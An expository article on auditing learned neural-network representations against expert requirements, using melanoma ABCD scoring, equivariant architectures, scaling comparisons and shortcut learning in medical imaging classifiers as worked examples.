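# Auditing learned representations against expert requirements

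## Hand-designed features and learned representations

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph of a mole, and returns a label or a score. It computes this from features, which are measurements of the input. For decades people chose the features by hand. For example, a dermatologist would decide that the number of colours in a skin lesion mattered, a programmer would write code to count them, and a statistical procedure would set the weight given to the count. Most image and speech classifiers now come from end-to-end learning, in which training fits every stage from raw input to output together by minimising one measure of error. The features inside such a model are unnamed numbers that happened to lower that error.

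An audit is a planned, recorded check of a trained model against requirements that experts have stated. The auditor of a hand-designed system can start from its list of features, but a learned system has no such list, so the auditor must first work out what the network measures and which of those measurements affect its answers. Melanoma, a form of skin cancer, is a convenient running example because dermatologists have written rules for recognising it and researchers have built melanoma classifiers with both hand-designed and learned features.

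### The two pipelines

Call the input $x$. The older design has two stages,

$$f(x) = h(\varphi(x)),$$

where $\varphi$ reduces the image to a short list of measurements and $h$ turns the list into a decision. An expert defines $\varphi$, which then stays fixed. Training fits only $h$. Given $n$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a loss $L$, a number that grows as the prediction departs from the label, the training procedure looks for

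$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(h_w(\varphi(x_i)),\, y_i\big),$$

with $w$ standing for the adjustable numbers inside $h$. The end-to-end form keeps the same shape and frees the first stage as well:

$$\min_{v,\,w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(h_w(\varphi_v(x_i)),\, y_i\big).$$

A single loss now fits both $\varphi$ and $h$. After each batch of examples, the procedure uses the chain rule of calculus to work backwards from the error through $h$ and into $\varphi$, so a wrong diagnosis changes the measurements as well as their weights. The loss refers only to the label $y$, so nobody has to define "border". Experts can still influence the result through the data, the labels or extra terms in the loss. The boundary between $\varphi$ and $h$ is also a choice, since one can cut a network after any of its stages and call everything before the cut $\varphi$.

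### Melanoma by hand: the ABCD score

Dermatologists examine moles with a dermatoscope, a hand-held lens that magnifies about ten times and lights the skin through a film of oil. Stolz, Riemann and colleagues (1994), in *ABCD Rule of Dermatoscopy*, scored 31 features visible through it on pictures of 62 benign moles and 95 early melanomas. A multivariate analysis kept four of the 31 and gave each a weight. Nachbar, Stolz and colleagues (1994), in *The ABCD rule of dermatoscopy*, then tried the resulting score on new patients, before surgery. The formula is

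$$S = 1.3A + 0.1B + 0.5C + 0.5D.$$

The last two columns of the table work it out for an invented lesion.

| Criterion | What the examiner counts | Range | Weight | Invented lesion | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry (A) | Axes, out of two at right angles, across which the halves differ | 0–2 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Border (B) | Segments, out of eight, where the pigment pattern stops abruptly | 0–8 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
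| Colour (C) | White, red, light brown, dark brown, blue-grey, black | 1–6 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Structure (D) | Network, homogeneous areas, dots, globules, streaks | 1–5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Total | | 1.0–8.9 | | | 5.1 |

A score above 5.45 counts as melanoma. Between 4.75 and 5.45 an early melanoma remains possible, and Nachbar and colleagues removed such lesions too. The invented lesion scores 5.1, which is in this suspicious range. Asymmetry across the second axis would raise its score to 6.4, enough for a diagnosis of melanoma. With one colour fewer, it would score 4.6 and count as benign. Abrupt edges in all five remaining segments would add only 0.5, the same as one extra colour. Anyone with the formula can calculate how much each feature changes the score before seeing a patient.

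In the notation above, $\varphi(x) = (A, B, C, D)$, where a trained observer measures the four features, and $h$ computes their weighted sum and applies the cut-offs. On 172 excised lesions of pigment-producing cells, the 5.45 threshold correctly classified 64 of 69 melanomas and 93 of 103 benign moles. All five missed melanomas scored above 4.75.

Patients usually meet the clinical ABCDE rule, which is for the naked eye. According to *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma*, a 2026 review, the first four letters date from 1985 and the E from 2004. In *What to look for*, the American Academy of Dermatology (AAD) lists them as asymmetry, border, colour, diameter (usually above 6 millimetres) and evolving. D is therefore a width in this rule but a count of structures in the dermoscopic one. For B, the AAD warns of an irregular, scalloped or poorly defined border, whereas the dermoscopic score gives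 points for a pigment pattern that ends sharply. Even specialists conflate the two rules. *A Comparison of Skin Lesions' Diagnoses*, a 2025 paper, for example, sets out dermoscopic scoring steps under the heading of the ABCDE rule. A requirement that a model "use D" would be ambiguous unless it named the rule.

### What the older form gave an inspector, and what it lost

Each quantity in a hand-designed system had a name, a unit and an author, so somebody could dispute it. One example is the 6-millimetre diameter cut-off used in melanoma detection. In *Melanoma Detection in Pigmented Lesions ≤ 6 mm Selected for Excision*, De Giorgi, Cecchi and colleagues (2026) found that 175 of 609 melanomas in their series measured 6 millimetres or less, and they treat the cut-off as a convention with no biological meaning. Because the cut-off was an explicit number, they could test an alternative to it.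 When they replaced the yes-or-no threshold with the diameter in millimetres, their statistical model separated melanomas from benign lesions better. They studied only lesions that doctors had already found suspicious enough to remove, so the figures don't describe moles in general.

Code can be checked in the same way. *OFS*, a 2026 paper on detecting skin cancer, defines each colour by thresholds on a pixel's red, green and blue values. Black requires all three values to be below 0.2. Red, as printed, requires a red value below 0.8 and green and blue values below 0.2, so every black pixel also qualifies as red. This may be a misprint, but a reader can find it from the definitions without running anything.

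A feature's name can still mislead. McGill, Khreis and Radaideh (2026), in *A Machine Vision Approach to Preliminary Skin Lesion Assessments*, programmed a computer to calculate the ABCD score. Their asymmetry measure folds the lesion's outline along each axis and checks how far the halves overlap. Nachbar and colleagues had judged asymmetry of colour and structure, which an outline does not show. Most of the work surveyed in *Incorporating Colour Information for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Melanoma from Dermoscopy Images* (2016) also measured asymmetry from shape. An inspector therefore has to read the definition that comes with a hand-designed feature as well as its name.

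A classifier built on hand-designed features cannot use anything that nobody measured. If two lesions produce the same measurements, $\varphi(x) = \varphi(x')$, then $h$ must give them the same output, however much training data it gets. The ABCD score sorts every lesion into one of $3 \times 9 \times 6 \times 5 = 810$ combinations. Two of the five melanomas that Nachbar and colleagues missed were nodular, a type that grows as a lump. These two showed neither two-axis asymmetry nor much variety of colour and structure. *Melanoma Skin Cancer*, a 2025 review, reports that the clinical rule has the same weakness with nodular, unpigmented and desmoplastic (scar-like) melanomas.

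Unlike $h$, doctors can use information beyond the four scores. *The Dermatoscopic ABCD Rule Does Not Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Malignant Melanoma* compared dermoscopy with and without the rule and found that sensitivity (the share of melanomas caught) was higher without it. One plausible explanation is that trained examiners use information the four scores omit.

### From engineered features to deep networks

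The first remedy was to measure more features. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Skin Lesion Classification, ABCDE Feature Quantification* (2025) describes a melanoma system with 122 hand-designed features, all related to the ABCD criteria. *Application of Machine Learning in Melanoma Detection* (2023), a review, describes another system that extracted 112 features and used an algorithm to select the 12 most relevant.

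General image recognition had followed the same path, with more elaborate features. In the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, the 2010 winners trained a classifier on two kinds of feature: SIFT, which records the directions of brightness change around a point, and a texture descriptor that compares each pixel with its neighbours. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives their error as 28.2%, counting an answer as wrong when none of five guesses matched the label. The 2011 winners also used engineered features and reached 25.8%. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto trained a network with 60 million adjustable numbers directly on the red, green and blue values of the pixels. Its error was 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. A year later the vast majority of entries used networks of the same family. Researchers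 had already trained networks on the pixels of handwritten digits in the 1990s, but the size of the 2012 margin settled most of the argument over whether features should be designed or learned.

Traditional speech recognition systems combined acoustic features, models of background noise and dictionaries of phonemes, the sound units of a language. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) trained a network to convert sound to letters without a phoneme dictionary. It reported 16.0% error on a standard set of telephone conversations, lower than any earlier published result. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) used the same approach for English and Mandarin, which would once have required two sets of specialists.

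Deep Speech still relied on a feature that people had designed long before. Its input was a spectrogram, which measures the power in each frequency band at each moment. "End to end" describes how much of the pipeline is fitted by training, which is rarely all of it.

### Melanoma from pixels

In *Skin Lesion Analysis Towards Melanoma Detection via End-to-end Deep Learning*, Li and Li (2018) compared the two designs for their entry in a melanoma competition. They could have trained one subsystem for each letter of the ABCDE rule and combined the outputs, but they chose an end-to-end design, mainly because the dataset had no labels for the individual features and adding them would have taken extra work. They also noted that a network cannot reliably estimate diameter or evolution from the image. The image itself lacks this information, since a magnified picture without a scale gives no reliable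 width and a single picture shows no change over time.

McGill and colleagues built both forms on the same 1,000 images, half of them malignant. Their network takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Three convolutional blocks, stages that slide small grids of weights across the image, reduce it to 64 maps of 28 by 28 values. A further stage condenses these into 64 numbers, and a last one turns the 64 into a probability $p$ that the lesion is malignant. For a colour image those sizes imply about 3.2 million adjustable numbers, where the ABCD score has four weights. Training set all of them by minimising the binary cross-entropy,

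$$L = -\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big],$$

in which $y$ is 1 for a malignant lesion and 0 for a benign one.

The network classified 78.5% of test images correctly, compared with 59.5% for the best classifier on the coded ABCD features and 50% for guessing. The 19-point gap is weak evidence about hand-designed features in general, because the study is small, its feature extraction is crude, and the source collection includes lesions such as basal cell carcinoma, which Nachbar and colleagues screened out before scoring. Kasmi and Mokrani's automated ABCD system, which appears in *Application of Machine Learning in Melanoma Detection*, had a reported 91.25% sensitivity and 95.83% specificity (the share of benign lesions cleared) on other images. Learned features also failed in a larger network, first trained on everyday photographs and then retrained by McGill and colleagues, which found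 4% of the malignant lesions.

### Layers, activations, directions and concepts

The stages of a network are its layers. A basic layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums, adds constants and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function $g$:

$$a^{(l)} = g\big(W^{(l)} a^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\big), \qquad a^{(0)} = x.$$

Hannun and colleagues used $g(z) = \min\{\max\{0, z\}, 20\}$, which replaces negative values with zero and caps values at 20. Each number in $a^{(l)}$ is an activation, and the whole list is the layer's representation of the input. In the melanoma network, the 64 activations before the output serve the same role as A, B, C and D in the hand-designed score, but nobody can look up what each one measures.

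A concept is a property that an expert can name and recognise in an input, such as a ragged border. The loss does not favour representing each concept in a single activation, so a concept may be spread over many. Auditors therefore work with directions as well as single activations. A direction is a vector $v$ in the space of a layer's activations, and the product $v \cdot a$ measures how far an input with activations $a$ lies along it. If this product rises and falls with the raggedness of the border, $v$ is a concept direction for ragged borders.

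Finished models are usually measured by held-out accuracy, which is accuracy on examples kept out of training but drawn from the same source. McGill and colleagues, for example, set aside a fifth of the images for their ABCD classifiers. Held-out accuracy counts correct answers regardless of how the model reached them, even if it used a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a valid reason for the decision.

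### Encoded and relied on

A representation encodes information if someone can recover it from the activations. A model relies on information if changing it, while holding everything else fixed, changes the output.

A network can encode a feature without using it. Suppose a toy network's last layer has two activations, $a_1$ for irregular pigment and $a_2$ for the amount of hair over the lesion, and its output is $0.8a_1 + 0 \cdot a_2$. The amount of hair can be read from $a_2$, but changing $a_2$ does not affect the output. If the second weight is 0.5 instead, the activations are the same, but a fall in $a_2$ from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1.0. Studying the activations alone therefore cannot distinguish the two networks. More generally, when the output is a weighted sum $w \cdot a$, moving the activations a distance $t$ along a direction $v$ changes the output by $t\,(w \cdot v)$, which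 is zero whenever $v$ is perpendicular to $w$.

The ABCD score has fixed weights, so an extra colour always adds 0.5. A deep network has further nonlinear layers between most of its representations and its output, so the effect of a change can differ from one lesion to the next, and an auditor has to make the change and observe the result. Holding everything else fixed is also harder in an image than in a formula. In the formula, an auditor can remove a colour from the invented lesion and leave the other three scores unchanged. In an image, painting out the lesion's blue-grey patch might also make its two halves match, and then a change in the output could come from the colour or from the symmetry.

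## How expert knowledge enters the training process

Experts who no longer define the measurements $\varphi$ can still shape them through the training examples, the functions the network can compute, the error that training minimises and the network's initial weights. Von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019) survey such methods in *Informed Machine Learning*. They use the title term for any method that learns from both data and a separate source of prior knowledge, such as an equation, a logical rule, a simulation or a known symmetry.

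The survey sorts the methods by where the knowledge enters: the training data, the hypothesis set (every function the model could compute under some setting of its weights) or the learning algorithm, which includes the loss. People can also apply the knowledge to the finished model by discarding predictions that conflict with a known constraint. The table places five common routes in this scheme. Pretraining fits only loosely, because the survey lists examples of it under training data but it affects the final model through the starting weights.

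| Route | Where it enters | What the expert decides | What holds after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting and labelling data | Training data | Which cases to include, and the right answer for each | Nothing exact |
| Augmentation | Training data | Which changes to an input leave the answer alone, or alter it in a known way | An approximate property, near the training inputs |
| Architecture | Hypothesis set | Which functions the network can compute at all | An exact property, for every input and every setting of the weights |
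| Added loss term | Learning algorithm | Which relation the outputs should obey, and how much a violation costs | An approximate property, near the inputs used to compute the term |
| Pretraining | Training data | An earlier task and its examples | Nothing exact |

### Selecting and labelling data

Training changes the weights $w$ in small steps of size $\eta$,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_w L\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

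where the gradient $\nabla_w L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Every example contributes one term to the sum. If a dermatologist adds a nodular melanoma to the training set, its term moves the weights towards a higher score for that picture, and a second copy doubles the effect. The label carries only the diagnosis. A dermatologist who recognised the lesion by its blue-grey patch supplies $y = 1$, and the reason never enters the calculation.

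Developers can add training data to correct a specific fault. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules bound to them, tended to produce compact, plausible structure in disordered regions, which are stretches of protein with no fixed shape. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, report that they greatly reduced this fault by adding training structures predicted by an older model, which usually shows these regions as long loose loops. Some errors remain. EMBL-EBI's guide *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* shows a predicted nuclear pore complex with invented structure in its disordered regions, and warns that AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts helices in such regions. The guide calls these errors quite rare and notes that a very low confidence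 score usually accompanies them.

### Augmentation

For augmentation, the expert names a set of transformations and what each should do to the answer. The training procedure draws $M$ of them at random, $g_1, \dots, g_M$, and minimises the loss averaged over the transformed copies:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} L\big(f_w(g_j x_i),\, g_j y_i\big).$$

For a diagnosis, $g_j y_i = y_i$, because rotating a photograph of a melanoma does not change the diagnosis. If the output is a set of forces on atoms, the forces must rotate with the molecule. Choosing the transformations takes expertise. A dermatologist could approve rotations and mirror images, since a mole has no correct orientation, but should reject large changes of hue, which could turn light brown into red and change the colour count.

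How well augmentation works depends on the transformation and can also depend on the architecture. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to classify three-dimensional shapes given as sets of points. A transformer is a network whose layers compare every element of the input with every other. They measured how much its class probabilities changed when they transformed a shape. On an artificial dataset, a few augmented copies per shape were enough for shifts, rotations and changes of scale. Transformations that distort angles needed many more copies, and even then accuracy was lower and the probabilities changed more. In another test, they trained on small transformations and tested on larger ones. The transformer remained largely invariant, but the accuracy of a simpler network, DeepSets, fell almost to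 chance when they shifted the shapes.

Coverage of the training data also matters. In *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), which has no built-in rotational symmetry, on randomly rotated molecules, then used it to predict the infrared and Raman spectra of 7,184 molecules. The mean scores were between 0.994 and 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. Larger networks generally broke the symmetry less. For a related task, averaging $N$ separately trained networks reduced the symmetry error roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so eight networks cut it to about a third.

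For one fluorinated molecule, however, the score ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 depending only on the molecule's orientation. Averaging the predictions over all orientations did not bring the spectrum any closer to the reference. The failures clustered in chemistry that was rare in the training set, such as triaryl phosphines, which appeared only once. Abbott and colleagues conclude that poor coverage causes the errors and that the broken symmetry is probably a symptom of it. An auditor could therefore treat an output that changes under an irrelevant rotation as a hint that the model has not learned that kind of input well.

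### Architecture

A network is equivariant to a set of transformations if

$$f(gx) = g\,f(x)$$

for every input $x$ and every transformation $g$ in the set. Rotating the input of an equivariant force model rotates its predicted forces by the same angle. Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same, $f(gx) = f(x)$, as a diagnosis should under rotation.

A two-number example shows why a designer can guarantee this and a training procedure usually can't. Let $x_1$ be the amount of pigment in the left half of a lesion and $x_2$ the amount in the right half, and let $g$ swap the halves. A designer who wants invariance can write the model as

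$$f_w(x) = w\,(x_1 + x_2).$$

Swapping the halves gives $w(x_2 + x_1)$, which is the same number for any value of $w$, so neither the training data nor training error can break the property.

Now give each half its own weight, $f_w(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The swap changes the output by

$$f_w(x) - f_w(gx) = (w_1 - w_2)(x_1 - x_2),$$

which is zero for all lesions only if $w_1 = w_2$. Augmentation favours equal weights, but a training run of finite length may stop at, say, 0.51 and 0.49. If the halves of the training lesions never differ by more than 1, the swap moves their outputs by at most 0.02, which is easy to miss. For a new lesion whose halves differ by 20, the output moves by 0.4. In a deep network the discrepancy is a complicated function of the input, and training reduces it only at the examples and transformations that it used.

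Convolution is the most familiar architectural constraint. It applies the same grids of weights at every position, so a feature detectable in one corner of an image is also detectable in another. The melanoma network of McGill and colleagues has this knowledge of position built in, apart from effects at the image edge and from downsampling the feature maps. An auditor can confirm an architectural property by reading the design, much as a reader can check the ABCD formula. But such a property doesn't guarantee that the network has learned anything useful. For example, a network that returns 0.5 for every photograph is invariant to rotation but can't distinguish one lesion from another.

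A built-in restriction can also exclude the right answer. Equivariant networks for molecules usually limit how finely their features can vary with direction, because the amount of computation rises steeply with that detail. Abbott and colleagues tested MACE, a network of this kind, on the electronic structure of slightly disordered gold crystals. When the limit was too low, MACE could not fit the finest components of the target, even on the single structure it was trained on. PET models of similar size, except the smallest in its simplest form, fitted every component and predicted them on new structures.

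### Added loss terms

An expert may know a relation among outputs without knowing any single correct output. Von Rueden and colleagues give the example of a lake, in which deeper water must be at least as dense as shallower water. The training procedure can add a term $V$ that measures violations:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \lambda V(w), \qquad V(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\{0,\ f_w(u_k) - f_w(v_k)\}.$$

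Here $u_k$ is a shallower point, $v_k$ a deeper one and $\lambda$ the weight given to violations. If the model predicts 1000.2 kilograms per cubic metre at 5 metres and 999.9 at 10 metres, the violation is 0.3, and the gradient lowers the first prediction and raises the second. Once the order is right, the pair contributes nothing. The term needs no labels, so the trainer can compute it for depths that nobody has measured. If a physical law is written as an equation, $V$ can be the squared difference between its two sides. The survey also includes a medical inequality, based on surgeons' experience that the number of lymph nodes containing metastases increases with tumour size.

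The guarantee is weak because the procedure checks only the chosen pairs and may allow some violation if that lowers the task loss. A larger $\lambda$ makes violations smaller but can reduce accuracy. Abramson and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2 needed carefully tuned penalties to keep its structures chemically plausible. Other penalties apply to an explanation of the prediction instead of the prediction itself.

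Some constraints on outputs can be enforced exactly. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026), a paper on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, describes layers that give zero probability to any output that would violate a rule. It ranks methods by the assurance they offer, from networks trained without stated requirements, through constraints imposed during training, to requirements built into the architecture.

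### Pretraining

In pretraining, people train the network on one task, then use the resulting weights $w_0$ as the starting point for training on the task they care about. The expert chooses an earlier task that is likely to need similar features. *Zatom-2* (2026), a model of molecules and materials, combines several such tasks, including predicting structures, energies and forces. Pretraining helps most when examples of the final task are scarce. For example, Abbott and colleagues pretrained PET on electron densities from one quantum-chemical method, then adapted it with little data to densities from a method that is more accurate but requires more computation.

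The second round of training can change every weight, so anything learned in the first round may be lost. The first round also may not help, as McGill and colleagues found with their network pretrained on everyday photographs.

### Does built-in knowledge still help at scale?

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that exploit computation have proved the most effective in seventy years of AI research, by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling cost of computation. In his account, building in human knowledge helps over the length of a research project, but much more computation becomes available over a longer period. He listed symmetries among the things designers should not build in. The roboticist Brooks (2019) replied six days later in *A Better Lesson*.

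Symmetry makes a good test of the argument, because physicists know it exactly and a designer can supply it through the architecture, through augmentation or not at all. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one. Both had to predict how simulated rigid objects move and collide. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant network's loss was about half that of the ordinary one at every training budget, from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations. The fitted curves were

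$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}},$$

with $C$ the number of operations. The uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, so the experiment cannot settle whether the gap would eventually close.

When Brehmer and colleagues reduced the number of distinct training examples and kept the computation fixed, the equivariant network's advantage over the ordinary network grew substantially. Data augmentation made the ordinary network just as data-efficient if training made thousands of passes over the data, but it made no difference with a single pass.

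In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules to predict energies and forces. The loss fell faster with scale in networks with more symmetry built in, a result less favourable to Sutton. The percentages below follow from their fitted exponents. Those in the data column hold if the amount of data limits the model.

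| Network | How it handles rotation | Fall in loss with 10× computation | Fall in loss with 10× data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Learns it from examples | 28% | 51% |
| EGNN | Built in, using vectors | 33% | 59% |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, using distances and angles | 44% | 68% |
| eSEN | Built in, using finer directional features | 60% | 82% |

These networks differ in more than symmetry, so the table alone does not prove that symmetry is the cause. A comparison within eSEN is cleaner because the design stays the same. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh allowed finer directional features in it, the loss again fell faster with computation. They also tried adding a loss term for the symmetry, using five random rotations of each molecule. Each training step then took six times as much computation, and the rate at which the loss fell with computation did not change.

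Their small-data result conflicts with that of Brehmer and colleagues. When the networks were trained on 1% of the molecules for 100 passes, augmentation stopped the unconstrained network from overfitting, but eSEN's lead kept growing with computation. The two studies differ in their tasks, architectures and number of passes, any of which could explain the disagreement.

AlphaFold 3 is the best-known case supporting Sutton's view. In *AlphaFold 2 & Equivariance*, Dauparas and Fuchs (2020) judged that an equivariant module probably contributed to AlphaFold 2's success. Abramson and colleagues left equivariance out of AlphaFold 3. They had found that removing most of the old module's complexity reduced accuracy only slightly, and its protein-specific representation was awkward to extend to other molecules. According to lecture slides from Princeton University (2026), the new module instead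 trains on 48 versions of each structure in parallel, each with a different random rotation.

AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than specialised tools in nearly every category tested. This is weak evidence about the effect of equivariance alone, because the team changed the training objective, the data and the architecture together. The team also introduced much of the expert knowledge in other ways. Random rotations replaced a built-in symmetry, and the added loops supplied knowledge about disordered regions. The team generates predictions from several random starting points to get the correct handedness of molecules and avoid slightly overlapping atoms.

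Later researchers have not settled on one design. An appendix to *Zatom-1* (2026) describes an equivariant version of the model that learned faster and scored higher on molecular tasks, but the model's successor, *Zatom-2*, kept the unconstrained design. Abbott and colleagues report that PET matched or improved on published reference models and needed less compute to run. In *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, the blogger chaitjo expects equivariance to remain useful for simulation and property prediction but to become less common in generative models.

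For an exact symmetry and a fixed training budget, the controlled comparisons favour building the symmetry into the model. They don't refute Sutton's claim about the long run, because the largest budget Brehmer and colleagues tested was about a millionth of what the largest language models of 2024 used. Dermatology offers few exact symmetries beyond rotation and reflection. The rule that a ragged border is suspicious, for example, has exceptions, so an architecture that enforced it strictly would be wrong for some patients. Most of what dermatologists know would have to enter through examples, labels and penalties, and then only a test of the trained model can show whether it took effect.

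### The features remain unnamed

None of the five routes lets trainers predict which features the network will form. Even when they get the behaviour they trained for, they may not know how the network produces it. Santos-Escriche and colleagues had to analyse their trained transformers to find out how the models had become invariant to rotation. A transformer computes a score for each pair of points, $x_i^{\top} B x_j$, where $B$ is a learned matrix. If $B$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score depends only on the points' lengths and the angle between them, which rotation does not change. The researchers found that the resulting attention pattern, which sets how strongly each point influences the others, barely changed under rotation. Training had required only correct labels on rotated shapes, which more than one internal mechanism can produce.

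Knowledge-based artificial neural networks, an older design described by von Rueden and colleagues, come closer to naming features because their designers assign each part of a logical rule to a particular neuron. The designers then add unnamed neurons and let training adjust all the weights, so a neuron's name describes its initial role and may not describe what it measures after training. A concept bottleneck, a layer trained to output concepts that experts have labelled, requires those labels for its training images, and Li and Li did not have them. A melanoma network could therefore be exactly invariant to rotation, and penalised whenever an extra colour lowered its score, while its developers still did not know whether any of its last 64 activations measured the border.

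## Why high test accuracy does not show what a model relies on

In this invented example, a melanoma classifier can use two cues. Irregular pigment is a valid cue and agrees with the diagnosis for 90% of lesions everywhere. Surgical ink on the skin is a shortcut. At the hospital that supplied the training photographs, doctors draw around lesions they already suspect, so ink agrees with the diagnosis for 95% of lesions. The clinic that later uses the model marks moles regardless of diagnosis, so ink agrees for only 50% there. In both places, half the lesions are melanomas and the two cues' errors are independent.

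| Cues the model uses | Held-out accuracy, training hospital | Accuracy, new clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Pigment only | 90% | 90% |
| Ink only | 95% | 50% |
| Both, weighted to suit the training hospital | 95% | 50% |

The last row comes from counting the lesions on which the two cues disagree. Among 1,000 lesions at the training hospital, they disagree on 140. Ink is right on 95 of these and pigment on 45, so a model that minimises errors follows the ink whenever the two conflict, and pigment never changes its diagnosis. At the clinic the cues disagree on 500 lesions, and ink is right on only 50 of them. A developer who chose by held-out accuracy would reject the only model that works in both places.

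*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2019 study of a real skin-lesion network that relied strongly on surgical ink markings.

### Underspecification

In the example, ink predicts the training labels better than pigment does, so training tends to favor ink. D'Amour and colleagues studied a different failure, in which the training data don't favor either cue. If ink agreed with the diagnosis 90% of the time, as pigment does, a model that used only ink and a model that used only pigment would both have 90% held-out accuracy. A training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

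One of their examples is an epidemic, in which infections initially grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average length of an infection in days. Early case counts determine only this difference. A model with $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 5$ fits them as well as one with $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 10$, since both give 0.3 per day. But the standard equations predict that about 23% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second.

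To look for the same effect in deep networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, varying only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on many more photographs, which differed only in the randomness of the final round of training. They then ran stress tests, which evaluate a model on inputs chosen to expose a particular weakness. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

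| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.5) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on standard ones. A copy's standard accuracy was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the corrupted images. The effect was much weaker on ObjectNet, so underspecification depends on the property being tested.

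The random seed used in training can also change how much a model relies on a specific shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT, with different seeds, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on held-out text. The team then tested them on sentences in which the pronoun could refer to a person named by profession, and measured the correlation between each version's preference for "she" or "he" and the share of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across versions.

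The medical evidence is more limited. Ten copies of a network for diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also differed in accuracy on some skin types. The difference was unlikely to be due to chance for one of these, Fitzpatrick type IV ($p = 0.03$), but D'Amour and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory.

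### Pneumonia across three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested whether radiology networks work on images from other hospitals, in what they believed was the first such test. They used 158,323 chest radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1% of the others.

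AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The score of 0.931 also overstated how well the network performed within each of the two training hospitals. It scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, about the same as networks trained on only one of those sources. Pooling the data had mainly helped it rank Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. A rule that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. It could often do so from a small part of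 the image, and the metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right were especially informative.

None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue, so Zech and colleagues directly varied how useful that cue was. They assembled five training groups of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two sources.

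| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network trained on the balanced group scored lowest on the internal test and highest on the external one. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its individual figures are imprecise, but we would expect this pattern if the network had learned to identify the hospital.

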